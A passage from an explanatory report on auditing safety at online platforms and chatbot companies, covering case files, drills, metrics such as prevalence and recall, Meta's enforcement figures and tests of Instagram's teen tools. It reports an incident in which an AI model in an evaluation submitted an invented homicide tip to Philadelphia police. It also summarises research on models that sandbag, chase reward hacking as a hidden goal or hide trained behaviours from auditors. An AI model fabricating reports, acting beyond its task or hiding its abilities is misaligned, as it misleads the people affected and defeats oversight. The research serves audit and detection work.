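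Tracing alerts forward misses conversations that should have raised an alert but didn't. The auditor therefore also works backward from signals outside the system, such as complaints from parents, police requests and news reports, and checks whether each one led to a case. This will find some of the 608 conversations in Pellow's sample that the filter missed, but only those that led to a complaint or another outside signal. To find the others, the auditor has to sample ordinary conversations or test the filter directly.

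Even a perfect set of case files shows only that staff followed the protocol, not that the protocol made anyone safer. But the files can raise doubts about its effect, for example if the same users return in crisis week after week.

### Interviews and drills

Interviews help explain what the files contain. An auditor might describe the same case separately to a manager, a day-shift employee and a night-shift employee, and ask each what they would do. If the manager recites the protocol but the night-shift employee would "message Dan", the company depends on Dan to handle such cases. Open questions are best at the start, because a closed question such as "Do you follow the protocol?" has an obvious right answer.

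Staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, worry about confidentiality agreements, or believe that speaking up will change nothing, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Employees whose pay depends on the company's success also have a shared interest in a favorable result. The paper recommends private interviews, anonymous surveys, whistleblower protection, and a clear explanation from management of what staff may disclose. Outside reviewers have an advantage because employees sometimes tell them about problems they never raised with senior management.

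In a drill, the auditor triggers the protocol and observes the response. At Pellow, the auditor could use a test account to send a message about self-harm in teenage slang at three in the morning, and time each step. One senior person at the company should know in advance, so that nobody sends an ambulance to an invented address. A drill can expose a disconnected phone number or an employee without the right permissions, which past cases may not show if the situation has never arisen. However, a successful drill is only one result, and staff who expect a drill will be unusually alert.

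### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident from 2026 shows how an auditor might apply these steps. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a website run by the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The website contained no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which cites Anthropic's report. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7.

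*Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), published by the small news site Novaknown, gives the fullest timeline. It reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic had begun reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving those it considered lower-risk until last. Starting with the most dangerous tests was sensible, but an auditor would still ask who had rated this one as lower-risk and whether they had considered that it let a model act on strangers' live websites.

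The police didn't hear about it for another nine days. Anthropic says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete, but Novaknown notes that, by the police's account, the company had already shut the test down on September 28. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". An auditor would want to see whether Anthropic had a written deadline for notifying outsiders, and whether it was counted from discovery or from the end of the review. This would help the auditor distinguish a flaw in the protocol, such as having no deadline, from a failure by staff to follow it.

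The test's rules were also incomplete. Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". An auditor who checked only whether Claude had followed the listed rules might have passed this run.

In this case, the harm was small. The notification email went to the police's spam folder, and no detective acted on the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also covers other incidents, describes the real-world impact as minimal. That accurately describes what happened, but it is little evidence of how well Anthropic's safeguards work, because the police's spam filter stopped the message. An auditor should rate the severity of a near miss by what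 could plausibly have followed, which here includes detectives wasting time on a murder case or questioning an innocent person.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. A follow-up audit could test the new monitoring system on the transcript of the Philadelphia run and variations of it. The case also supports Brundage and colleagues' argument that audits should cover the whole company, because an audit of Anthropic's public products alone would not have examined this test.

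### Checking that the list of cases is complete

The cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic show how easily a company can miss cases even when it is looking for them. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents on July 30. Preparing for a review by METR, an outside evaluator, exposed an error in that search before METR had read anything. While gathering files for the review in August, staff found that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

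Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is useful evidence, but an auditor would not rely on it alone, because one of the company's own models did the reviewing and the four incidents were already known. The auditor could read a random sample of the transcripts that each stage cleared, and plant altered or invented incidents to see whether the search catches them.

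The false tip, which came to light a few weeks later, doesn't contradict the result, since Anthropic considers it much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. But it would be worth finding out whether the search covered that transcript and, if so, how Claude rated it.

### Compliance reviews of safety frameworks

Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, which set out how they will keep catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company follows its framework, and neither can many of its own employees and directors. Homewood and colleagues propose that companies hire an independent reviewer to check. At the time, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews. Homewood's co-authors include Brundage and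 staff of METR, which the paper discusses as a possible reviewer.

The proposal uses the methods described above, but leaves much of the design to the company, including the choice of auditor. The "Big Four" accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run a compliance review and handle secrets, but have little experience with frontier AI. Evaluation organizations such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI, but have little experience with compliance reviews or handling secrets. The paper also considers consultants, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors, and favors a Big Four firm that brings in technical experts.

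Another decision is what the reviewer may see. The paper divides the evidence into four tiers:

- Structural evidence shows how the company intends to govern itself, and includes organization charts, board minutes and interviews with executives.
- Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows how it puts those intentions into practice.
- Operational evidence comes from daily work. The reviewer interviews staff, sits in on meetings and follows a process from start to finish.
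- Technical evidence includes system logs, test results and the reviewer's own tests, among them drills of the company's response to incidents.

The reviewer also needs to turn the framework's promises into things that can be checked. One method is to break each promise into controls and test a random sample of them. For instance, a company might promise that its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to release, will stay accurate after release. The controls could include assigning two named people to monitor it, reviewing possible threats every quarter and meeting after each new release. Companies can instead rate the maturity of each process on a five-level scale, but Homewood and colleagues think this goes further than a compliance review needs to.

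They combine these choices into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organization | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the framework's promises as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
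| Disclosure | Public statement that a review took place | Public result; summary for customers, industry bodies and government | Public summary; fuller results for the same groups |
| If the company falls short | No delay to any work | Delay some work until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some work until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

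The expected benefits are better compliance and more justified trust inside and outside the company. The evidence comes from other fields, including research that found employees performed better when they expected an audit. The paper does not test a review at an AI company.

The drawbacks are easier to foresee. A reviewer who learns about a company's security weaknesses could leak or misuse that knowledge, and the paper cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce this danger with supervised reading rooms, restricted access for each reviewer and a log of every file opened. Reviews also take money and staff time, though a company can save some of this by appointing one person to deal with the reviewers and by fixing obvious problems in an internal review first. A reviewer who wants to keep a large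 client may be too generous, so the paper advises against hiring a firm that also sells the company other services. That advice would make it harder to use an evaluation organization that the company already pays to test its models.

Vague promises are a more basic problem. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative", and Anthropic's said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a promise Anthropic could not break whatever it did. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with conditional commitments that specify when the company must consult experts. They also suggest that reviewers list every promise too vague to check, which would be valuable even if the review found no violations.

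The timing of a review affects how far the reviewer can trust what they see. If a review happens every January, staff may behave differently that month, which the paper calls "review-time behavior". A review triggered by a major release makes use of this effect, because staff are then most careful when the risk is highest. It also gives the company a reason to resist the review, since a bad result could delay the release.

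The paper considers the first two packages within reach of leading companies, but the minimalist one would provide very little assurance. Its reviewer would see mostly documents the company wrote about itself, with no logs or case files to check them against. The paper acknowledges that such a review may miss gaps in compliance. The public would still hear that a Big Four firm had reviewed the company's safety framework, and many people would assume this meant more than it did. The more ambitious package is a better starting point, particularly if the reviewer can trace some cases as well as interview staff.

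Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could commit in advance to delaying certain work if it fails a review in key areas, but they would also let it choose which findings it agrees with. A company under pressure to release a model could then avoid a delay by disputing the finding that would cause it. It would be safer to let the reviewer's finding stand unless a third party, or at least the board, overturns it in writing.

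These reviews do not assess whether the framework and the company's use of it are sufficient to control the risks. The paper assigns that question to a separate "adequacy review".

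## Evidence from numbers: performance metrics and how auditors check them

Case files show how a company treated individual users, but nobody can read every case at a large service, so companies summarize their safety work in figures. An auditor has to determine whether a figure measures harm or only the company's activity before checking whether it is correct.

### Counts of activity

Many published safety figures count work done, such as posts removed, accounts closed or reports sent to the authorities. These counts can rise because the company is catching a larger share of the harm, or because there is more harm to catch. Suppose users upload 1,000 harmful posts to a service in January, and it removes 900. In February they upload 5,000, and it removes 3,000. Removals have more than tripled, but the number of harmful posts left up has risen from 100 to 2,000.

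Reported totals also depend on counting rules. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) describes the rules for Facebook and Instagram. If Facebook removed a post with four photos, Meta counted five pieces of content, but it counted the same post on Instagram as one. Meta left out anything it blocked before publication, so better prevention could have lowered the total.

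American platforms send reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, called CyberTips, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Meta's apps sent more than 2.6 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Congress in 2024 that the company finds and reports more such content than anyone else in the industry. But MLex, a legal news service, reports that an NCMEC official later testified that Meta's reports were often unhelpful and hindered the police. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a ruling against Meta over harm to children, cites similar testimony from the commander of the state's unit for internet crimes against children, who called most of Meta's tips "junk tips". About 75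 percent of Meta's tips for New Mexico also required a warrant because nobody at Meta had reviewed them.

California will soon publish a count of this kind for chatbots. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting on July 1, 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online. The law doesn't require operators to report how many users the chatbot has or how many conversations called for a referral, or to have the count audited. The report may include "only" the listed items, so an operator that wanted to provide a denominator would have to publish it elsewhere.

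Suppose Pellow reports 40,000 referrals. If all of them were warranted and its filter catches 39 percent of conversations about self-harm, more than 60,000 other such conversations got no referral. A rival with the same users and a much better filter might report 90,000 referrals and look more dangerous. The count would also rise if the filter flagged homework questions about *Romeo and Juliet*, or showed one user the crisis line 20 times.

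Some percentages also measure activity. Meta's "proactive rate" is the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. For suicide and self-injury content on Facebook, the rate was 98.8 percent in the last quarter of 2021. The rate leaves out harmful content that Meta never acted on, so it would be the same whether Meta had missed a hundred such posts or a million. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) acknowledges that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

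### Six more useful measures

The following metrics reveal more about harm, or about how well a company responds to it.

| Metric | Definition | What a good figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all views, messages or conversations that contain a given harm | A few users who see a great deal of it |
| Precision | Share of flagged or removed items that are truly harmful | Everything the company missed |
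| Recall | Share of truly harmful items that the company caught | Harmless items it caught as well |
| Time to action | Time from the harm, or the first warning, to the response | Very long waits, and cases nobody opened |
| Reversal rate | Share of appealed decisions that the company overturned | Mistakes that nobody appealed |
| Repeat harm | Share of victims harmed again, or of offenders who offend again, within a set period after the company acted | Offenders who return under a new name |

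Pellow's claim that its filter was "98 percent accurate" referred to precision, and the 39 percent was its recall. A company can usually raise one by letting the other fall. If the filter flags only the most obvious cases, precision goes up and recall goes down.

The same mistakes can look common or rare depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that Meta wrongly removed less than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content. Both figures can be correct, but only the first measures precision, because its denominator is removals rather than all content.

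When checking time to action, an auditor should ask for the slowest cases and those still open, as well as the average and median. If Pellow answers 98 cases in 5 minutes each and two in 10 hours each, the average is about 17 minutes and the median is 5. An auditor who saw only those two figures would not know that two people in crisis had waited 10 hours.

Calculating a reversal rate requires data on individual appeals. Meta reported about 200 appeals and 95,300 restored items for suicide and self-injury content on Facebook in late 2021. Dividing restored items by appeals would not give a reversal rate, because Meta also restores content that nobody appealed.

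How often offenders cause harm again depends heavily on how many chances a company gives them. *Meta's Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, from After Babel, describes a court filing in which a former Instagram safety chief said Meta had a 17-strike policy for accounts involved in sex trafficking. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court has ordered a one-strike policy for adults who sexually exploit children on Meta's platforms.

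### What prevalence leaves out

Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares prevalence, the share of all views that are of content that breaks Meta's rules, to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. To estimate it, Meta samples views and has reviewers label the content. A post that a million people saw therefore counts for more than a thousand posts that nobody saw. The sample can also include harmful content that Meta's filters missed, which makes prevalence more informative than a count of removals.

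However, the result depends on what the company samples and what it defines as harmful. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the measurement excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, where an adult might approach a child. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, objects that the huge number of total views can mask high rates of harm, and that harmful content is not counted if Meta's rules don't cover it.

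Dinzeo (2026) reports that an Instagram data scientist told the New Mexico jury that content banned under Meta's rules makes up 0.35 percent of what teenagers see. At that rate, a teenager who looked at 300 posts a day would see about one banned post daily. But in a Meta user survey with 270,000 responses, 13 percent of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week, according to Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) reports a similar 2021 finding about nude images.

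These numbers are compatible because prevalence is a share of views and the surveys give a share of people. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition. Respondents can misremember or misunderstand a question, but a survey can cover private messages and experiences that the company's rules don't mention. An auditor should ask for both prevalence and survey data. The share of daily users who saw at least one harmful item is also useful. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calls this "user reach".

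### How much a sample can prove

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 views at random and finds 12 harmful ones, a prevalence of 0.12 percent. Another sample would probably give a slightly different figure. Auditors express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Here the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.21 percent. If the company had reported 0.16 percent the previous quarter from a sample of the same size, the fall to 0.12 percent would be weak evidence of improvement.

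Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many views. A more efficient method is to sample more heavily where harm is likely and correct for this afterward, so that a view with ten times the chance of selection counts a tenth as much. At Pinterest, an image-sharing service, Dobi and colleagues found that this method raised the share of harmful items in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11.

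Recall is harder to estimate because the auditor has to look for harm that the company missed. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 conversations, and reviewers find that 8,000 of those are truly harmful. Precision is 80 percent. The auditor then reads a random sample of 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and finds 10 harmful ones, or 0.2 percent. This suggests that the filter missed about 1,980 in total:

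Recall = 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 1,980) ≈ 80 percent

But this estimate is based on only 10 conversations. The filter could plausibly have missed between about 950 and 3,640 conversations, so its recall is between roughly 69 and 89 percent.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that people who evaluate their own work have a perverse incentive to keep such samples small. If this company checked only 100 unflagged conversations, it would have an 82 percent chance of finding nothing harmful and could then report a recall of 100 percent. The same result would be consistent with a recall as low as about 21 percent. An auditor should therefore reject any recall figure that lacks a confidence interval or a sample size.

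A chatbot that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 0.1 percent, because a chatbot with that rate has a 5 percent chance of passing them all. As a rule of thumb, when a chatbot passes every test, its highest plausible failure rate is 3 divided by the number of tests. In a million real conversations, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 1,000 failures. This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use.

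### Checking a published figure

An auditor starts with the metric's definition, which may contain a mistake. Meta's *Precision* gives an example in which a precision of 98 to 99 percent means that Meta "incorrectly identified" 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items as violating. It should read "correctly identified."

The auditor next traces the data lineage, the path from the original logs to the published number. The auditor picks some events from the raw logs and checks that they reached the final calculation, then picks some items from the calculation and looks for them in the logs. This can expose a missing country, a duplicated file or a filter that drops deleted accounts. Auditors can only do this if the company keeps the right records. Pinterest's system, for example, stores each sampled item with its weight and label, along with the versions of the policy, the instructions and the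 AI model that produced the label.

The auditor then recomputes the figure from the raw data, preferably with new code, since rerunning the company's program would repeat any mistakes in it. The figure will still be wrong if the labels are wrong, so the auditor has experts relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. The sample must include items labeled harmless. In the example with 12 harmful views, checking only those 12 would not reveal any missed cases. If the original reviewers had missed one in 1,000 of the other 9,988, the true number of harmful views would be about 22.

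Labeling errors in the other direction are just as serious when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 views are harmful, and the labeler wrongly marks 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. This adds about 100 false cases to the 100 real ones, so the measured prevalence is twice the true figure. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them:

True prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

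Here, the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the labeler marks as harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the labeler marks as harmful. With a measured prevalence of 0.19 percent, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a recall of 90 percent, the true prevalence is about 0.1 percent.

The experts may also disagree with each other. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. The auditor should compare such figures with the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each randomly mark half of the answers as bad will agree 50 percent of the time, but if they each mark 1 percent, they will agree 98 percent of the time, so high agreement about a rare harm may mean very little. Where agreement is low, the auditor reads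 the disputed cases to see whether the labelers need training or the policy is unclear.

Finally, the auditor checks whether the company has changed how it measures. On Instagram, the reported prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta says it only "appeared to increase" because new training and review procedures changed how reviewers labeled the samples. That may be true, and an auditor could test it by having today's reviewers relabel the earlier sample.

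Auditors need to check reported improvements in the same way. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says the prevalence of the same category on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in the first half of 2026, and attributes the fall to large language models finding more violations. But Meta had announced in March that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence. An auditor would want to rule out the possibility that part of the fall came from the new measurement method rather than better enforcement.

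### EY's assessment of Meta's figures

Meta has paid for one prominent outside check of its figures. It promised an independent audit in August 2020 and chose the accounting firm EY in May 2021, according to *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (Sarang, 2020). EY's report, signed on May 6, 2022, covered Facebook and Instagram's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 and the internal controls behind them, at the level of reasonable assurance.

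EY judged Meta's controls against a general framework that companies also use for financial reporting, and the figures against Meta's own definitions. Sarang writes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that EY inspected records, recalculated figures and had access to dozens of employees. Meta (2022) explains that the controls included computing each metric at least twice and investigating any difference above 0.1 percent. EY concluded that the figures were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

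This opinion makes it unlikely that Meta invented or badly miscalculated the numbers, but EY gave no assurance about Meta's policies or how the company identified, labeled and acted on content. If reviewers had consistently overlooked one kind of abuse, the prevalence figure could have been far too low and still "fairly stated". Meta also published no prevalence figure for child sexual exploitation on either platform that quarter, so EY had none to check. Sarang, a Meta program manager, acknowledged that independent assessments of the company's safety systems were also important.

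In 2026, the New Mexico case examined Meta's enforcement reports using internal documents and sworn testimony. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found the reports insufficient to inform the public of the risks to young users. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that the reports assess Meta against "its own ability to detect problems". This criticism fits the proactive rate better than prevalence, which includes content that Meta failed to detect. But Lubin's broader point also applies to prevalence, because Meta writes the definitions and supervises the labeling.

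KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports two results for the same update. By OpenAI's internal figures, unsafe responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm fell by about 65 percent, while independent clinicians who reviewed difficult test cases found a drop of 52 percent. Neither percentage is enough to work out how often responses are still unsafe, because that depends on the starting rate. A 65 percent reduction from a rate of 10 percent leaves 3.5 percent, and from 1 percent it leaves 0.35 percent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the error rates on its own hard tests as "not representative of average production traffic", and the same would be true of the clinicians' cases if they are similar. An auditor would need a random sample of real conversations from before and after the update.

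### Gaming, and who should choose the metrics

A metric becomes less reliable once a company has to meet a target for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Staff can shorten response times by closing cases unread, lower prevalence by narrowing the definition of harm, and reduce reversals by making appeals difficult. Companies can also have honest reasons for some of these changes. In early 2025, Meta relaxed its enforcement to allow more speech and, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), cut mistakes in the United States by half. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose over the same period from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09 percent, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Fewer wrongful removals are a benefit, but a target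 for mistakes alone would not have shown the rise in violent and graphic content. Paired targets, such as precision with recall or response time with response quality, are safer.

The New Mexico judgment contains a target that would be easy to game. Meta must report its current rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material and improve it by at least 5 percent over five years. A low starting figure would make this target easier to meet. The judgment doesn't specify how to calculate the rate, which requires an estimate of the material that Meta missed. From a baseline of 60 percent, a 5 percent improvement would bring the rate to 63 percent, a change too small to detect reliably with a sample like the one in the recall example.

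To make gaming harder, auditors could choose the metrics or change them from year to year, so that the company cannot prepare for a known test. New Mexico asked a court for something similar, a child safety monitor for Meta. The court refused, partly because the monitor would have decided both which "pollutants" to test for and what level of each was acceptable. This is a fair objection to giving one body both powers, but an auditor can choose what to measure while a legislature, regulator or court sets the limits. Changing every metric each year, however, would make it impossible to follow trends.

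A workable compromise is to fix a small set of metrics for several years and let the auditor add others without notice. The company would have to keep its raw data so that the auditor could calculate the new figures for past months, when the company didn't know they would be measured. Pinterest's system shows that this is practical, since one daily sample can yield prevalence figures by country, part of the product or age of the content. If the logs recorded users' ages, an auditor could ask in July how much harmful content 13-year-olds had seen at night in March.

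## Evidence from direct tests of the product

Case files and metrics come from a company's own records. An auditor who tests the product creates new evidence and can choose situations that the company never recorded. The auditor's access limits what a test can reveal. Anyone can open an account, but only the company can provide a version of its model without safeguards, let an auditor look inside the model, or hand over its training records.

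| Access | What an auditor can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public accounts | How the live product treats a user; whether an advertised safety feature works | The cause of a failure, how many users it affects, and whether the company knew |
| Special interface with safeguards off | What the model can do if its safeguards fail; how much each safeguard contributes | Abilities that the tester doesn't manage to draw out; differences from the version customers use |
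| Model internals | Signs of behavior that the model does not show or admit to in conversation | The meaning of many of these signs |
| Training records | Which data and methods shaped the model; whether it had already seen the test questions | Side effects that nobody intended; anything missing from the records |

Auditors with deeper access still need to test the product through a public account, because an auditor who studied only a model's internals could miss a broken age check in the app.

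### Ordinary accounts: Instagram's teen safety tools

Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024, with stricter default settings for teenagers. A year later, a group including Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, published a test of whether Instagram's safety features worked. According to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), Meta's website had 53 entries about such features, and the researchers tested 47, leaving out four that were not mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons. Béjar ran the first tests in March 2025. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, joined for a second round in June and July.

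The researchers set up accounts in three roles: a teenager with the default settings, a supervising parent, and someone trying to contact or harass teenagers. For each feature, they specified when it should react, tried it and recorded the screen.

| Rating | Features | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 (64%) | No longer available, or easy to get around in under three minutes |
| Yellow | 9 (19%) | Worked, but with a serious limitation, such as being off by default |
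| Green | 8 (17%) | Worked fully, without the user having to find it and switch it on |

In March, an adult's account could message a teenager's account that did not follow it, although Meta had said this was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed the problem later. Daily Sabah reports that anti-bullying filters did not react even to phrases from Meta's own press release about them. The nighttime quiet mode and the requirement that parents approve changes to settings worked as advertised.

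Meta replied that the report misrepresents its efforts on teen safety, according to TribLive, and SA Observer quotes the company as calling it "misleading" and "speculative". The individual findings are hard to dismiss this way because each is a simple event with a screen recording, and Meta could rebut one by showing the feature working. "Speculative" would more fairly describe claims about how much harm the failures caused, because the researchers did not measure how often teenagers come across harmful content or strangers.

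The percentages are weaker evidence than the recordings. Fairplay's press release *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025) states that just 17 percent of the tools worked as Meta described. But a feature that did exactly what Meta had promised could still get a yellow rating because users had to switch it on. Meta's list also consisted of announcements, some about discontinued features, and the total counts each one equally. The published breakdown of the red ratings covers only 29 of the 30: nine features that the researchers could not trigger and 20 that were easy to evade. An auditor would learn more from the findings on individual features, but would still need Meta's records to find out how long each feature had been broken and who knew.

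### Simulated children and chatbots

Most Instagram features either respond to a test or don't, but a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, so an auditor has to run many conversations with invented users. For Pellow, these might include a 13-year-old who gives her age at sign-up, another 13-year-old who claims to be 18 but mentions eighth-grade homework, and an adult who sends the same messages. If all three get the same romantic role-play, Pellow's age rules had no effect in those conversations.

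The wording of the messages can matter more than the choice of chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark called RealityTest to measure whether AI systems disclose that they are AI. When users asked directly, 17 text models disclosed it between 8 and 92 percent of the time. The phrasing of the question explained 26 to 37 percent of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10 to 18 percent. Child safety is a different subject, but an auditor who uses one wording per topic probably also risks measuring mainly the effect of that wording. Because adults often imitate teenagers badly, Pellow's auditor could use phrases from real conversations with identifying details removed.

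It helps to score two steps separately. A chatbot first has to recognize that the user is probably a child, which *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* tested, and then change its behavior. If Pellow's chatbot guesses the age correctly and continues the role-play anyway, better age detection will not fix the problem.

By simulating children, the auditor can test the product without involving real ones, but can't learn how many children write such messages or what happens to those children afterward. The auditor also can't see from a public account whether a trained employee at Pellow read the conversation. Rare failures are easy to miss, even in 1,000 conversations.

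### Turning the safeguards off

When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether it has the ability to comply. Brundage and colleagues call this problem "refusal contamination". Partly for this reason, their list of access types includes versions of a model with minimal safeguards. It also includes permission to train the model further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not.

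An auditor with this access can also measure each safeguard separately. Suppose that with the filter off, Pellow's model gives an unsafe reply in 10 percent of conversations about self-harm. The filter misses 61 percent of such conversations. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, about 6 percent of the conversations get past both safeguards (0.61 × 0.10). But if the slang that gets past the filter also makes the model more likely to reply unsafely, the figure could be as high as 10 percent, in which case the filter would prevent no unsafe replies. To find out which is true, the auditor has to test the safeguards together as well as separately.

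Even with the safeguards off, a model might hide an ability by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team tried to work out which of ten models were doing this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to the models' answers alone was not enough. One team and ten models were too few to produce a reliable detection rate. Several other methods looked promising, including some that examine a model's internals. But Taylor, Black and colleagues tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, and they do not consider the results strong evidence that the methods would have worked during it.

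### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can test an auditing method by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to look for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues did this with a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing the task as intended. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that skilled people can uncover a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck.

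For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search many times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to confess to it. Some flattered users, some tried to make users emotionally attached, and some subtly favored Russia's interests. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each search, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

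Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of searches. The three best tools, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised the success rate to between 52 and 58 percent. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less. On the group of models easiest to audit, they raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models trained most effectively against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

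One reason is that a clue is useful only if the investigator knows what to do with it. Some of the models cheated on programming tests, and an internal tool detected activity related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. It also ignored useful tools and followed false leads. These results show that a company can grant access to internals without making the audit much more effective. They do not prove that such access is of little value, because a more capable agent might do better with the same tools.

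The results are more encouraging for companion chatbots, because the agent reliably found flattery and attempts to create an emotional bond through conversation alone. An auditor with a public account has a reasonable chance of finding them too, although the agent's allowance of ten guesses per search was generous. Pellow's staff might stop taking an auditor's suspicions seriously if nine out of ten were wrong.

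False alarms were also common in an experiment on much simpler models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) prepared 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke, and planted one flaw in each of 24. For example, some flawed models underestimated the risk for a group of patients, and others treated a known risk factor as protective. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only submit patient data and read the predictions, audited each model three times. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models.

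But it also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed the check. Most of those described something real but too small to count, while 15 percent of all the checkable reports described something not in the model. A purpose-built script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, though they knew in advance what kinds of flaw to look for.

Access to the internals of two of the models barely improved GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of them. Neither model had a planted flaw, so this comparison doesn't show whether access to internals helps to find one. The models also use only 25 facts about a patient and return a number. A chatbot accepts any text, so nobody can search its behavior as thoroughly. Queries alone may be enough to audit a simple score, such as one that ranks Pellow's conversations by urgency.

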